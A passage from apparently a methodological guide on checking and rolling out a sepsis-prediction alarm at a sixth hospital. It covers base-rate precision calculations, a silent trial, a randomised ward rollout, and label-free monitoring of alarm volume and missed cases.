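4. Recalculate precision for the local base rate. Suppose the alarm catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 4.9% of other patients. If 6% of patients at the first five hospitals have sepsis, precision there is 44%. If the rate at the sixth is 2%, precision is 20%, which only just meets the requirement. With 20,000 admissions a year, staff would see about 240 correct alarms and 960 false ones, or a little over three alarms a day.

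5. Run a silent trial. The model scores live patients at the sixth hospital, but the staff don't see the scores. This exposes problems that old records can hide, such as blood results that arrive too late. The hospital uses the first months to set its own threshold and a later period to test it. A hundred sepsis cases would take about three months to collect and would give recall a standard error of about 5 points.

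6. Test what people do with the alarm. A silent trial can't show whether nurses respond or patients benefit. The hospital could introduce the alarm on different wards in random order and compare how soon treatment starts and how patients fare.

7. Keep monitoring. The number of alarms, the share of missing inputs and the spread of scores are available every day without labels, and a sudden change in any of them is a reason to investigate. Checking only the patients who triggered an alarm would measure precision but not recall. Among the other patients, about 1 in 120 would have sepsis, so a random sample of 200 would contain only one or two missed cases, and the hospital would do better to search all its records for the clinical criteria. It should also expect some correct alarms to look false, because early treatment can stop a patient from ever meeting those criteria.
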